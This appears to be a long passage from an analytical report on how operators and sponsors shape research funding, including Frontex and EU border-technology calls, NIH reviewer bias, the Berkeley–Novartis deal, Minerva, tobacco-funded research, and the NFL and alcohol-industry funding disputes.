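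Innovate UK Business Connect's *Horizon Europe 2026-27*, a guide for British applicants, notes that calls in the civil security programme can require certain partners, including civil society organisations. None of the six border topics requires a civil society organisation.

The age-test topic raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Many young asylum seekers arrive without papers, and the authorities' estimate of their age affects where they live, what support they receive and which legal procedure applies. Methods include interviews, X-rays, dental examinations, DNA analysis and AI analysis of images, and the Commission acknowledges that none is fully reliable. It wants one project, worth €1.33 million, to compare the methods and their risks to fundamental rights. The project is not allowed to develop new tests, so its members cannot use the grant to build a product.

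Researchers will have to compare two kinds of error. The sensitivity of a test for identifying children is the share of children it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of adults it correctly identifies. With a sensitivity of 90%, the test would class ten out of every hundred children as adults. An authority can often move the cut-off so that fewer adults pass as children, but it will then class more children as adults. A border force and a child's lawyer may disagree about which error is worse.

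Border forces are worth involving because they know how officials use these tests in practice. But they also have an interest in how the tests they rely on perform in the comparison, and the Commission does not require anyone who represents the children to take part. Applications closed on 5 November 2026, and evaluation continues until March 2027, according to Horizonte Europa's *Opportunities in the call-2026 of Cluster-3 “Civil Security” Horizon Europe* (2026), a presentation by Spain's advisers to applicants. The winner may still include a children's organisation voluntarily.

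### A consortium from the inside

Martins's study is one of the few accounts of how researchers experience this system. Martins had worked on two EU-funded security projects, helped write many other applications, attended trade fairs and carried out studies for the Commission. The article combines public documents with short recollections of these events, a method called autoethnography. The method suits a field where much of the record is secret, but the recollections come from one participant, who wrote them down afterwards, and readers cannot check the private conversations.

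The most revealing example is a project that Martins did not join. In 2021 a consortium that included companies, a navy and applied research institutes invited the Oslo institute to take part in a Horizon Europe proposal on maritime surveillance. The partners already had the drones and sensors, and wanted money to make them work together. The institute would have gained funds and perhaps new posts, but it declined because its specialists in ethics and the social effects of technology expected to have almost no influence on a project whose design was largely settled.

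These ethics specialists chose not to join; nobody excluded them. If others make the same choice, a surveillance project will lack the people most likely to question it, and those who do join may be more comfortable with its aims.

Martins concludes that Frontex exerts "epistemic control" over border research, or control over what people come to know. There is good evidence that the agency had influence at several stages, but weaker evidence of how much it changed. EU security research already concentrated on technology before the 2020 agreement. In *Building the biometric state*, Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, puts EU funding for biometrics since 1998 at about €290 million, most of it for public security uses over the last 15 years. Frontex may have influenced a programme that was already moving towards the research it wanted.

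Frontex also funds research itself. In 2022 it launched grants for universities and non-profit organisations. Each funded project must produce a new technological concept, a proof of concept or a prototype. Projects must also fit the agency's mission, so a study critical of that mission is unlikely to qualify.

Universities can work for border agencies outside any grant programme. *Border Labs* (Akkerman, 2026) collects many examples, mainly from desk research. Its publishers, the Transnational Institute and the Dutch group Stop Wapenhandel, campaign against Europe's border policy and the arms trade. The openly partisan foreword is by Michele Lancione of the Polytechnic University of Turin, which has produced maps for Frontex. Lancione argues that most of these ties are commercial contracts or services, which usually do not need approval from a university ethics committee. The Transnational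 Institute also reports that university spin-off companies have marketed heartbeat detectors and supposed AI "lie detectors" for border control, and names Frontex among the buyers of such technology. These cases are worth checking, but they cannot show how common such ties are because campaigners chose them.

### What the ethics checks catch

Horizon projects must pass an ethics assessment, which could in principle correct for a narrow call. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates and campaigns on automated decision-making, spent 18 months trying to find out how well the assessment works for border technology. It examined more than 20 projects and requested documents from the REA.

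*No Access to Border Tech* reports that the REA limited AlgorithmWatch's requests to ten documents per project, then treated requests about several projects as one, which in practice left three documents for each. The REA released the grant agreement for one project, NESTOR, with 170 redacted pages. Two other projects had published almost none of the reports they were supposed to make public. AlgorithmWatch could not find out enough about the ethics review process to establish whether the reviewers were independent.

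It did find that only one border security proposal under Horizon 2020 (the previous programme) or Horizon Europe had failed on ethical grounds. Between 2014 and 2022 the EU gave more than €250 million to 49 projects on border technology. A single rejection does not prove that the checks are lax, since reviewers can ask for changes and some applicants may avoid proposals they expect to fail. But reviewers rejected that proposal, EMERALD, because they thought it had potential military uses, which Horizon rules restrict, so no border proposal had failed over its possible effects on migrants.

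Even the rule on military use is hard for outsiders to interpret. *Blurred Lines* (Chiusi, 2024) describes funded projects whose own documents named military bodies as possible users or customers. One was ROBORDER, which worked on unmanned systems for border surveillance. Its external ethics adviser complained that nobody had discussed or evaluated the consequences of possible military use, although many seemed obvious. The Commission replied that reviewers had judged these projects exclusively civilian and had judged EMERALD otherwise, but it didn't explain the difference. The projects may have complied, because the Commission's guidance allows technologies with both civilian and military uses if the intended application is civilian.

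AlgorithmWatch also found that many projects' ethics work dealt mainly with data protection and research integrity. Those are proper concerns for a trial with volunteers, but a team can obtain everyone's consent and store the data safely while developing a device that border guards will later use on people who cannot realistically refuse. AlgorithmWatch found that some of this technology had left the laboratory, including surveillance output from a project called ANDROMEDA, which was used in Greece.

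### The lie detector and its ethics papers

One dispute was over who could read a project's ethics assessment. In 2016 the REA signed a grant agreement for the project, iBorderCtrl, to test new border checks on travellers. One check was an automated lie detector that analysed tiny facial movements while a traveller answered questions. The grant came four years before Frontex's agreement with the Commission, so it is not evidence of what Frontex did under that agreement.

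Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who became a member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents. The REA released some of them in January 2019 and withheld others, mainly to protect the consortium's commercial interests. Breyer sued. According to a case summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's General Court partly annulled the decision in December 2021, finding that the REA had overlooked his request for papers on the project's authorisation and had wrongly withheld general discussion that did not depend on the consortium's own design.

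The REA could still withhold assessments of the legal and ethical implications of this particular system. In a statement on the appeal, *Breyer appeals court ruling on secretive EU AI „video lie detector“ research*, Breyer objected that the public could read about the reliability and legality of such technology in general, but not about the legality of the technology the EU had paid to develop. *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, by the digital rights network EDRi, points out that the court did recognise a public interest in democratic oversight of surveillance research, including whether public money should pay for it. But the judges held that Breyer had not shown that this interest outweighed commercial confidentiality.

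The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023 but found two mistakes in the General Court's reasoning, according to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm DeBandt. The General Court had suggested that the public interest was partly met because EU institutions and governments could ask for information about the results. The Court of Justice said that confidential access for officials is no substitute for public access. The General Court had also relied on the consortium's duty to respect fundamental rights, but the Court of Justice said that this duty does not create a presumption that the consortium fulfilled it, and so cannot justify refusing documents that would let people check. Neither mistake changed the outcome, because the General Court had made both points only for completeness.

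Breyer later put the released papers online, as described in *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*. The final judgment came more than four years after the REA's decision. Rights-focused research can therefore be done in an operator's field, with public money, and still be of little use to the people it concerns. Anyone who counted only published studies would wrongly conclude that nobody had examined the question.

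### The case for practitioners

The Commission's main argument for involving border forces is that too much security research goes to waste. It wants projects to start from a need practitioners have identified and to plan how the results will be used. An EU official complained to Martins that consortia assemble "a puzzle that is dismounted after the demonstration", because the partners stop working together when the grant ends. Martins agrees that many of the resulting technologies, perhaps most, find neither a market nor a user.

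If public money is to pay for border equipment at all, it should pay for equipment that works and gets used, and border guards can help with this. They may know that a sensor will fail in heavy snow, or that an officer cannot hold a tablet and search a lorry at the same time. The Commission requires their assessment halfway through projects under all four technology topics, when the engineers can still make changes.

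Practitioners may not be the source of the needs the Commission wants to meet. At Frontex's headquarters in 2018, a senior official told Martins that practitioners "never ask for the technology" because they are too busy. The official said that industry and academics came up with the ideas. If that is still true, some of the operational needs in the calls may have begun as products that companies hoped to sell.

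The Commission now wants more practitioners to judge proposals as well. In July 2026 it asked people with operational experience, including in border security, to register as independent expert evaluators, in order to make research respond to real operational needs, as ERA Portal Austria's *Security practitioners invited to join Horizon Europe evaluator pool* (2026) reports. A border guard on such a panel may have no connection with any applicant but still work for an agency that would use the winning technology, which could affect how they score it. The guard would take a direct part in selection, unlike Frontex, whose support is only vaguely described, but would serve as an individual expert and not as the agency's representative.

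Frontex is also seeking more influence over the successor programme for 2028 to 2034. On 30 April 2026, it called for the "proactive involvement of EU agencies in research programming" (Frontex, 2026). The Commission has proposed doubling the programme's budget, according to Biometric Update's *Frontex sets biometrics, AI research agenda for Horizon Europe 2028-2034*. Frontex's research priorities include autonomous surveillance by air, sea and land, AI that predicts risks, and contactless biometric checks. It wants border forces to "predict and prevent" rather than react to events. Frontex did not list fundamental rights among its priorities, so a topic on them would probably have to come from the Commission or the member states.

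## Operators on the committee that reviews proposals

When the European Commission asks border guards to help score research proposals, it assumes that their knowledge of the job will improve the selection more than their attachment to the job will bias it. Any funder that appoints reviewers with a stake in a field makes the same assumption, and few can check it. Danielle Li, an economist, measured both effects at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The reviewers there are scientists with a stake in their own specialities.

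### What a close reviewer adds and costs

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an early version of the study, describes how the NIH awards its main research grant, worth $1.7 million on average. Each proposal goes to a standing committee with a theme, such as cell signalling. Up to three members read and score it first, and the committee uses these scores to drop a third to a half of all proposals without discussion. The members discuss the rest and vote anonymously. The NIH's institutes fund proposals in order of score until their money runs out, and depart from that order in fewer than 4% of cases, so the committee's score effectively decides which proposals are funded.

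Committee members have their own tastes. In a guide for applicants, one reviewer described thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Simply comparing close and distant applicants would prove little, because good scientists attract more citations and also tend to write better proposals. Li avoided this problem by using the committees' two kinds of member. An average meeting has 17 permanent members, who serve for four years and typically give first readings to eight to ten proposals each, and 13 temporary members, who read one or two. The two groups have similar scientific records, and many people serve in both roles at different times, but the permanent members have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the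 same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

The study also needed a measure of how good each proposal was, including the rejected ones. NIH applicants often submit work that is nearly finished, and they publish it whether or not they win. Li matched the words in each proposal's title to papers that the applicant published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the citations those papers later received. In simplified form, the model is:

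chance of funding = a + b₁ × (close permanent members) + b₂ × (quality, if a permanent member is close) + b₃ × quality + adjustments for the applicant's record, the meeting and the total number of close reviewers

Here b₁ measures bias, which is the advantage an applicant gets from a close reviewer regardless of the proposal's quality, and b₂ measures expertise, which is how much more the committee responds to quality when an influential member knows the area.

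Both bias and expertise affected funding decisions across 93,558 applications. Bias alone raised an applicant's chance of an award by 0.5 percentage points, from an average of about 21%, for each additional permanent committee member who worked in a similar area. An applicant would have needed a proposal about a quarter of a standard deviation better to gain as much on merit. But committees also responded over 50% more strongly to quality when a permanent member worked in the applicant's area, which hurts weak applicants because a specialist can see what is wrong with their work.

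Li then recalculated the awards as if the committees had treated close applicants the same as unconnected ones. About 2,500 decisions changed, fewer applicants from the permanent members' own areas won, and the funded research produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li still regards the bias as a problem, especially for newcomers who decide not to enter a field because it looks clubby.

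The net gain from close reviewers is small compared with the differences between committees. At a quarter to a third of committees, better proposals were less likely to be funded. Some of these committees may have had a good reason, such as a preference for new investigators, whose papers attract fewer citations.

Reviewers are sometimes harsher on work close to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment in which reviewers judged intellectually closer applicants more harshly. Li had allowed for this, since a reviewer may see a close applicant as a competitor. A panel's make-up can also matter in ways unrelated to its members' subjects. Banal-Estañol (2023), in *Similar-to-me effects in the grant application process*, found that panels with few women tended to penalise female applicants, while panels with more women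 did not. Panels from the Russell Group, an association of leading British universities, did not favour teams from the group.

### Why an operator differs from a close colleague

Li's study supports letting specialists judge work in their own area, but that support applies only partly to operators. The NIH bars an applicant's co-authors, advisers, students and colleagues from discussing the proposal or voting on it, so Li measured only the bias that these rules miss. A border guard who scores a surveillance system that their own agency may use has a more direct interest. The company experts who advise the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research on the safety of advanced AI, may have one too.

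Scientists' preferences also offset one another to some extent, because one member's favourite proposal competes with another's. Reviewers from a single agency are more likely to lean the same way, and a few of them can change the result on a small panel. In the period Li studied, NIH members scored proposals from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst), and the final score was the average. If one of 30 members gives a proposal 5.0 instead of 2.0, the average worsens by 0.1. On a panel of five, it worsens by 0.6, which could easily prevent the proposal from being funded.

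An operator may also dislike a proposal because it is close to the operator's work. A border guard may know more about pushbacks than anyone else on a panel and still prefer that nobody studies them. In Li's results, closeness helped applicants on average. With an operator on the panel, closeness could help a team that wants to improve a technology and harm a team that wants to investigate it, and an average across both would not show the difference.

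Citations are a poor measure of an operator's contribution because they don't show whether a device works on patrol, which practitioners know best and scientists may not know. Citations also don't cover questions that a panel rejected and no one else studied.

Li's theoretical model of a committee is more useful here because it describes when a biased reviewer's advice is worth having. Suppose the committee wants to fund only proposals whose likely quality exceeds some bar, U. A neutral reviewer recommends anything above U, but a reviewer who gains an extra benefit, B, when work in a certain area is funded recommends anything in that area above U − B. The committee can still learn something from the biased reviewer's recommendation if B is small, but once B passes a certain limit, it learns nothing and does better to ignore the recommendation.

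The model assumes that the committee knows which proposals the reviewer has a stake in, and so can discount the advice. NIH committee members can often guess a colleague's stake from their published work. They would find this harder if the reviewer came from an operator that keeps its purchasing plans secret.

### Novartis at Berkeley

In 1998, the University of California, Berkeley, gave Novartis, a Swiss maker of drugs and agricultural products, a formal vote on research funding. Under the terms listed in Times Higher Education's *$25 million way to go*, Novartis agreed to pay the university's department of plant and microbial biology $25 million over five years for unrestricted research. A committee of three Berkeley representatives and two from Novartis would divide up the money. Department members who signed a confidentiality agreement could also use the company's private genetic databases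 through terminals in the department's laboratories.

If the committee decided by majority, Novartis could not award or refuse money alone, but it needed only one Berkeley member's support. The Berkeley members also had a reason to keep the company satisfied, since they might want it to renew the agreement after five years.

Novartis also got the first chance to license 30% to 40% of the discoveries, while the university kept the patents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spotlight*. The company could read the work of graduate students and junior researchers before publication. Kreeger reports in *University Bargains with Students' Rights* that the university had not consulted the students about this and that many were angry, though many also said Novartis had never interfered with a publication or slowed their work.

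Critics had feared that Novartis would take over the Berkeley department's agenda. Lawrence Busch, a sociologist at Michigan State University, led a team of ten that released an external review of the agreement in 2004. The team concluded that the agreement had had minimal direct effects on the university, a finding that Gutierrez and Altieri (2004), two Berkeley critics of the deal, acknowledged in *Reflections on the Berkeley-Novartis report*. According to a San Francisco Chronicle headline quoted by IPBiz (2004), a patent blog, the deal had done no harm, but the reviewers urged universities to avoid such deals in future.

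That is some evidence that a company can hold a minority of the seats without redirecting a department's research. But Novartis had offered unrestricted money to a department whose research already interested it, so it may have had little reason to use its votes. A company that wanted to prevent a particular study might have behaved differently. Five years in one department is also a small sample.

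The review found a more serious problem outside the committee. In late 2003, Berkeley refused tenure to Ignacio Chapela, an assistant professor who had been an outspoken critic of the agreement. According to a press report reposted by CropChoice, the review found "there is little doubt" that the relationship with Novartis was a factor in the decision. The review suggested that the deal had given administrators a potential conflict of interest, but it took no position on whether Chapela deserved tenure. The university granted him tenure in 2005.

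Even without a Novartis vote on Chapela's case, young researchers who watched it could reasonably have concluded that criticising the university's sponsor was risky, and some might have avoided questions that would lead them to criticise it. A record of how the five committee members voted would not show this effect. The finding of minimal direct effects is therefore less reassuring, because a sponsor's most important effects may be indirect.

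### Minerva and the anthropologists

The Pentagon had much more control over the review of its social science programme than Novartis had at Berkeley. In April 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced the Minerva Research Initiative, which would pay universities to study subjects of interest to the military. OB Rag's *Military's Social Science Grants Raise Alarm* (2008), a repost of a newspaper report, puts the initiative's budget at $50 million and says Gates wanted help with questions such as how terrorists find recruits and why the Taliban had recovered. Other topics included the Chinese military and the workings of Saddam Hussein's regime, which researchers could study using documents taken from Iraq after the invasion.

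Anthropologists raised two objections, the first about who would judge the proposals. In a letter that May, Setha Low, president of the American Anthropological Association (2008), supported the programme's aim of using research to reduce armed conflict but asked the government to let civilian agencies run the programme. Low named the National Science Foundation (NSF), the NIH and the National Endowment for the Humanities, which had spent decades building networks of respected reviewers. Savage Minds' *AAA Conference Call on Minerva* (2008) adds that the association wanted reviewers who understood anthropology's ethical standards.

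An army officer could tell a panel what commanders do not know about a province. But an anthropologist would be more likely to ask whether villagers who spoke to a researcher would be safe if the army read the results. A panel that never asks this might fund a study that endangers the villagers. An independent panel could still consult the officer.

The second objection was to the source of the money. The Network of Concerned Anthropologists, a group that included professors from American University and George Mason University, argued that dependence on the Pentagon could make universities an "instrument rather than a critic of war-making". Choosing better reviewers would not resolve this objection, because the Pentagon would still decide what the programme was about.

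The government agreed to part of what the association wanted. The Social Science Research Council describes a two-track system in which the Pentagon continued to invite and review some proposals itself and the NSF reviewed others. Even on the NSF's track, the Pentagon could choose some of the panel members. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, reported that the Pentagon planned to spend $8 million through the NSF that year.

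Gustaaf Houtman, editor of the journal Anthropology Today, did not think this made the review independent, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers fear Pentagon will infiltrate anthropology*. The journal predicted in an editorial that the programme would "undoubtedly influence our research agenda".

An operator's influence is harder to assess when it chooses a reviewer than when its own staff sit on the committee. Everyone on the Berkeley committee knew which two members represented Novartis. A professor whom the Pentagon picked for an NSF panel might have no military connections and intend to be fair. But the Pentagon could still pick professors who were comfortable with its research questions, and none of them would have to declare a conflict of interest. Li's study suggests that this would work because reviewers tend to favour research close to their own, even when they have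 nothing material to gain.

Minerva's two tracks could have provided a good test of whether reviewers affect what gets funded, because both had the same sponsor and overlapping subjects. If the NSF's panels had chosen noticeably different projects than the Pentagon's did, the reviewers would be a likely reason, although the two tracks may have attracted different applicants. The anthropologists' prediction about their whole discipline is harder to judge. Minerva was tiny compared with the US military's $85 billion research and development budget in 2009, but social scientists have far fewer sources of large grants than engineers do.

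In March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was scrapping its social science research, which ended Minerva. It cancelled 91 studies, including studies of migration and the effects of climate change. Letting civilian reviewers choose the proposals, as the anthropologists had asked, could not have prevented this, because the Pentagon had always controlled the budget.

### Tobacco executives and scientists at the same funder

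The closest comparison between an operator's choices and those of independent reviewers comes from the tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research, which opened in 1988. A board of scientists judged some of the projects. The centre's directors, who were tobacco executives, chose the others without peer review, through a process the centre called "special review".

*Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) compares the projects from the two routes. *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* (Bero) gives more figures from the same work.

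| | Scientists reviewed the projects | Executives chose the projects |
|---|---|---|
| Awards, 1989–1993 | $11.2 million | $4.0 million |
| Subject | 70% on indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke | Almost two-thirds on secondhand smoke |
| Support for the industry's position | Less likely | More likely |
| Use by the industry to oppose smoking restrictions | Less likely | More likely |

Bero later told the National Academies workshop that none of the peer-reviewed projects dealt with secondhand smoke, but the figures above are less absolute. If 70% dealt with other pollutants, up to 30% may have dealt with tobacco smoke, though the contrast between the routes is still large.

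Within the subject of secondhand smoke, the executives mostly chose projects that measured how much smoke people were exposed to, and few that studied its effects on health. The industry often argued that non-smokers breathed in too little smoke to cause serious harm, so even an accurate measurement of low exposure in a well-ventilated office would help its case.

The industry used data from two of the executives' projects at hearings on federal rules for workplace air quality, and data from a third at a congressional hearing on banning smoking on aircraft. Six researchers funded by the centre testified at government hearings, and every statement they submitted supported the industry's view that secondhand smoke was harmless. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in one study the centre had funded, which had concluded that good ventilation could keep the air clean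 despite moderate smoking.

Because both routes belonged to one funder and ran in the same years, differences between tobacco companies and other sponsors cannot explain the gap. But nobody assigned projects to the routes at random. The executives may have used special review for studies they had decided they wanted, and scientists might have approved some of those too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how different the funded projects would have been if scientists had judged all the same proposals.

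The peer-reviewed projects were not free of the companies' influence either. In 1992 the centre removed tobacco smoke from its mission statement, and its research then moved away from the health effects of secondhand smoke. Barnes and Bero suggest that the peer-reviewed projects may also have helped the industry by giving the centre credibility and drawing attention to other pollutants. They inferred this motive partly from the pattern of grants, so it is less certain than the pattern.

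The industry's older Council for Tobacco Research had also combined a scientific advisory board of well-regarded researchers with a private route for funding. From 1966, the companies' lawyers took direct responsibility for many of the council's funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 it spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects", which lawyers helped select and design. A scientist who joined the advisory board could have done honest work there and still made the council's other research look more independent than it was.

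The centre closed in 1998 as part of the legal settlement between the tobacco companies and 46 US states. Two years later Philip Morris, one of its founders, opened a research programme with a similar structure. Outside scientists reviewed the proposals, as at the NIH, but an anonymous committee inside the company then reviewed the projects and had to approve them. Most of the outside reviewers whom the company named had earlier ties to the tobacco industry, and at least three of the six members of the advisory board had worked with the old centre.

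### Police research and the meaning of independence

Tobacco executives had an obvious reason to want particular results. Police officers and prison managers are public servants, and research on their work may fail without their involvement. In the United States, much of this research comes from the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), part of the Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs, which also gives money to police forces and other criminal justice agencies.

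The National Research Council's *Strengthening the National Institute of Justice* (2010) credited the institute (NIJ) with a part in most major criminal justice initiatives of the previous 40 years. But it found that the NIJ lacked the independence, leadership, funding and working practices of more successful federal research agencies. The council warned that the lack of independence might give others opportunities "to inappropriately influence NIJ's programs".

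After consulting former directors and looking at how other federal research agencies worked, the National Research Council recommended leaving the National Institute of Justice in its parent office, but with much more independence, guaranteed by Congress. It also wanted "greater involvement of the research and practitioner communities".

These two recommendations are compatible if independence means freedom from the institute's political and administrative superiors. They can look contradictory because a police chief who helps choose research is an operator with influence over it. But a Department of Justice official who steers a grant towards a favoured programme does so out of public view, whereas researchers on a panel can answer a police officer who explains to them that a proposed experiment would require a night shift to ignore emergency calls.

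Greater independence from the department would still leave open how much weight that officer's score should have. Practitioners should judge whether a force could carry out an experiment, and researchers should judge whether its control group is large enough. If a panel combines both judgements in a single score, an officer who dislikes a study of police violence can mark it down, and the applicant will never learn whether the objection was practical or political. Separate scores would make this easier to spot, and would let a funder reject a proposal as impractical without also calling it bad science.

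The National Institute of Justice later wrote that the way it reviewed applications had drawn perhaps more attention than any other operational issue in the evaluation. John Laub became the institute's director the same month the council published its report, and he was the first director with a doctorate in criminal justice. In *The National Institute of Justice Response*, he welcomed the report as a blueprint for turning the institute into a leading scientific agency. The institute's *Responding to the NRC Report* (2011) describes its formal reply, which covered the council's recommendations on governance, scientific integrity and transparency, among others. The council had wanted officials to reconsider moving the research out of the office if, after five years, the problems persisted or the government had not made the changes.

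## Changing the outcome after review: vetoes, trial design and redirected budgets

Better reviewers help only if their ranking decides where the money goes. In 2015 the NIH had a promise of $16.3 million from the National Football League (NFL) for a study of brain disease, and a rule kept the league out of choosing the proposal. The league objected to the scientist whose proposal ranked first, and the NIH ended up paying for the study itself.

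### The NFL and Boston University

The study concerned chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a degenerative brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. The league had an interest in it because such blows are part of its players' job. In September 2012, soon after the suicide of the linebacker Junior Seau, the league pledged $30 million for research on medical conditions common among athletes, according to WGBH's *NFL, NIH End Partnership For Concussion Research With $16M Unspent* (2017).

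The NFL's money was to go through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that directs private donations to the agency's projects. According to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Democratic Committee Investigation Finds NFL Improperly Attempted to Influence NIH* (2016), the agreements between the NFL, the NIH and the foundation left the NIH in control of the science, including the review and award of grants. Four research plans went ahead over the following year. In 2014 the NIH recommended a fifth, which would follow people with a history of repeated head impacts for three to five years. That July, the NFL agreed to pay $16.3 million of the expected $17.5 million cost.

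In May 2015 the NIH's neurology institute gave its top ranking to a proposal from Robert Stern, a Boston University professor who had criticised the NFL. Over the next three months, NFL officials and members of the league's medical advisory committee argued that Stern was biased and that conflicts of interest had tainted the review. One of their complaints, ABC7 News reports, was that a reviewer had once co-written a scientific paper with one of Stern's colleagues.

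The NIH bars an applicant's co-authors from scoring a proposal, so the league was appealing to a real principle. But this reviewer was connected only to a colleague of the applicant, and barring such connections would exclude many of the people who know a small field best. That September, an NIH advisory council unanimously found the league's claims baseless. According to 6abc's *NFL health officials confronted NIH about researcher selection*, the neurology institute's director, Walter Koroshetz, called the choice of Stern's group "highly meritorious". Koroshetz said the NIH had used taxpayers' money because the research was so important and nothing suggested that the league was still willing to pay.

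The dispute became public in December 2015, when ESPN reported that the league had vetoed the use of its money. An NFL spokesman told Fortune (2015) that the story was inaccurate, that the league had no veto and that the NIH made all funding decisions. Formally this was correct, since the league could not stop Stern's study and did not. But none of its donation was spent on the study, so the NIH could choose Stern only because it had other money.

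Democratic staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee investigated and concluded in May 2016 that the league had improperly tried to influence the selection. They rejected the league's argument that Stern's project was not the long-term study it had asked for. In their view, the NIH had protected the integrity of its review, but the foundation had failed to act as a proper intermediary between the agency and the donor.

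The league rejected the allegations. Jeff Miller, its executive vice president for health and safety, told the investigators that the league had raised its concerns through appropriate channels. The foundation's account partly supports his, since it said it had passed the concerns to the NIH under an agreement between the two. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a donor should be able to complain about a named scientist while it still holds the money.

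The investigation was also the work of one party. In September 2016 Republicans on the same committee said they did not have all the facts and asked the health department's inspector general for an independent review. *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study* (Fainaru-Wada and Fainaru, 2016) reports that the Republicans' letter suggested NIH officials had engaged with the league's representatives throughout the process. If so, the league may have had some reason to think its opinion was welcome. That would not excuse an attempt to remove Stern, but it would make the NIH partly responsible for the confusion.

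The partnership expired on 31 August 2017 with more than half of the $30 million unspent. The NFL then distributed the remaining $16.3 million and added $1 million. It gave $7.65 million to the Department of Defense for research on concussion among military cadets and college athletes, and the same amount to an NIH-funded study of patients with head injuries at 18 sites. The NIH's institute on ageing received $2.25 million for dementia research of its own choosing.

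These were reputable projects with federal funding, and the league expected them to improve understanding of CTE. But this time the league chose the recipients. The two largest grants went to studies that follow people after a concussion or another head injury, whereas Stern had proposed to study people who had taken repeated blows, a more awkward subject for a sport in which such blows are routine. The NIH had committed public money that it could have spent on other brain research. Nobody can name the scientists who lost grants as a result, so they do not appear in any account of the dispute.

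### A trial that its sponsors had reason to like

In the NIH's trial of moderate drinking, the damaging contact with sponsors came before the competition for funding. The scientific question was a good one. Many studies had found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among non-drinkers, but some of the non-drinkers had given up alcohol because they were already ill, which makes drinkers look healthier by comparison. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance determines who drinks. The NIH's alcohol institute planned to enrol nearly 8,000 people worldwide, according to Public Citizen, a campaign group that had criticised the trial's funding. Some would have one drink a day and the rest would abstain.

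Such a trial is expensive, so the institute's staff looked for money. PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018) describes "early and frequent engagement" with the alcohol industry from 2013. Scientists who were to run the trial also met companies and asked for donations. According to the NIH's later investigation, quoted in the BMJ news report *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* (2018), executives heard that the trial could supply the strength of evidence experts would need before recommending drinking "as part of a healthy diet".

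This wording described the trial's value in terms of one possible result, though it didn't promise that result. It would have been equally accurate to say that the trial might provide the evidence needed to advise people against a daily drink, but that would have been less likely to persuade a brewer to fund it.

The trial was to cost about $100 million, most of it from companies that sell alcohol. MDLinx's *NIH withdrawal from controversial trial leaves the question* puts the NIH institute's commitment at $20 million and the planned private donations at $67.7 million, from Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. But the title page of the protocol, *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mukamal, 2017), lists only the institute as the funder.

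The trial had been fully under way for about a month when the New York Times reported on the meetings with industry on 17 March 2018. Within days, NIH director Francis Collins ordered an investigation. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew its support on 9 June, and Collins announced the end of the trial on 15 June. By then the trial had spent $11.8 million of the private donations, according to Healio (2018), in addition to any public money. "So many lines have been crossed that people were frankly shocked", Collins said, according to *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*, a history of the question.

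The investigators found serious irregularities in how the institute had developed the funding competition. They also thought the contacts between staff and industry appeared to "intentionally bias the framing" of the trial's scientific premise. Peer reviewers could do little about either problem because, by the time they compared proposals, the institute had spent years discussing with possible sponsors what kind of trial to hold and what it could show.

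### How a trial can find a benefit and miss a harm

The NIH also cited the trial's design as a reason for stopping it. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018) reports concern about whether the trial would properly address other effects of moderate drinking, such as cancer. The main outcomes were cardiovascular, and planned follow-up averaged about six years. Heart attacks and strokes are common enough among older people at high risk to produce useful numbers in that time. Alcohol raises the risk of several cancers, but these are less common and may take much longer to appear.

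A trial that can detect a benefit to the heart may still miss a rise in cancer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4,000 people drink daily and 4,000 abstain, and that 600 of the abstainers have a heart attack or a similar event during the trial. If a daily drink cuts the risk by 15%, about 510 drinkers will have one. Chance alone typically changes the difference between two such groups by about 31, so a difference of 90 would stand out. Now suppose that 80 abstainers develop an alcohol-linked cancer and that drinking raises this risk by 10%. About 88 drinkers will develop one, but chance typically changes this difference by about 13, so the trial would probably miss the eight extra cancers.

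The researchers could then accurately report fewer heart attacks and no statistically significant rise in cancer. A company could quote both findings, and many readers would take the second to mean that a daily drink does not cause cancer. Following more people for longer would reduce this problem but cost more.

This imbalance alone does not show bad faith. Every trial needs a main outcome, and the claim that most needed testing was that moderate drinking protects the heart. A public funder with no industry money might have chosen a similar design and left cancer to other kinds of study. What staff told the executives is stronger evidence of bias. It gives readers good reason to wonder whether the design was just a practical compromise, and the answer would have affected how much people trusted a favourable result.

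Cancelling the trial also meant that moderate drinkers still don't have the answer it was supposed to give them, though the way officials paid for the study had made its results hard to believe. In the National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts*, a later committee reached no conclusion with high certainty and considered such certainty unlikely without a randomised trial.

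### The Atomic Energy Commission and the missing cooling tests

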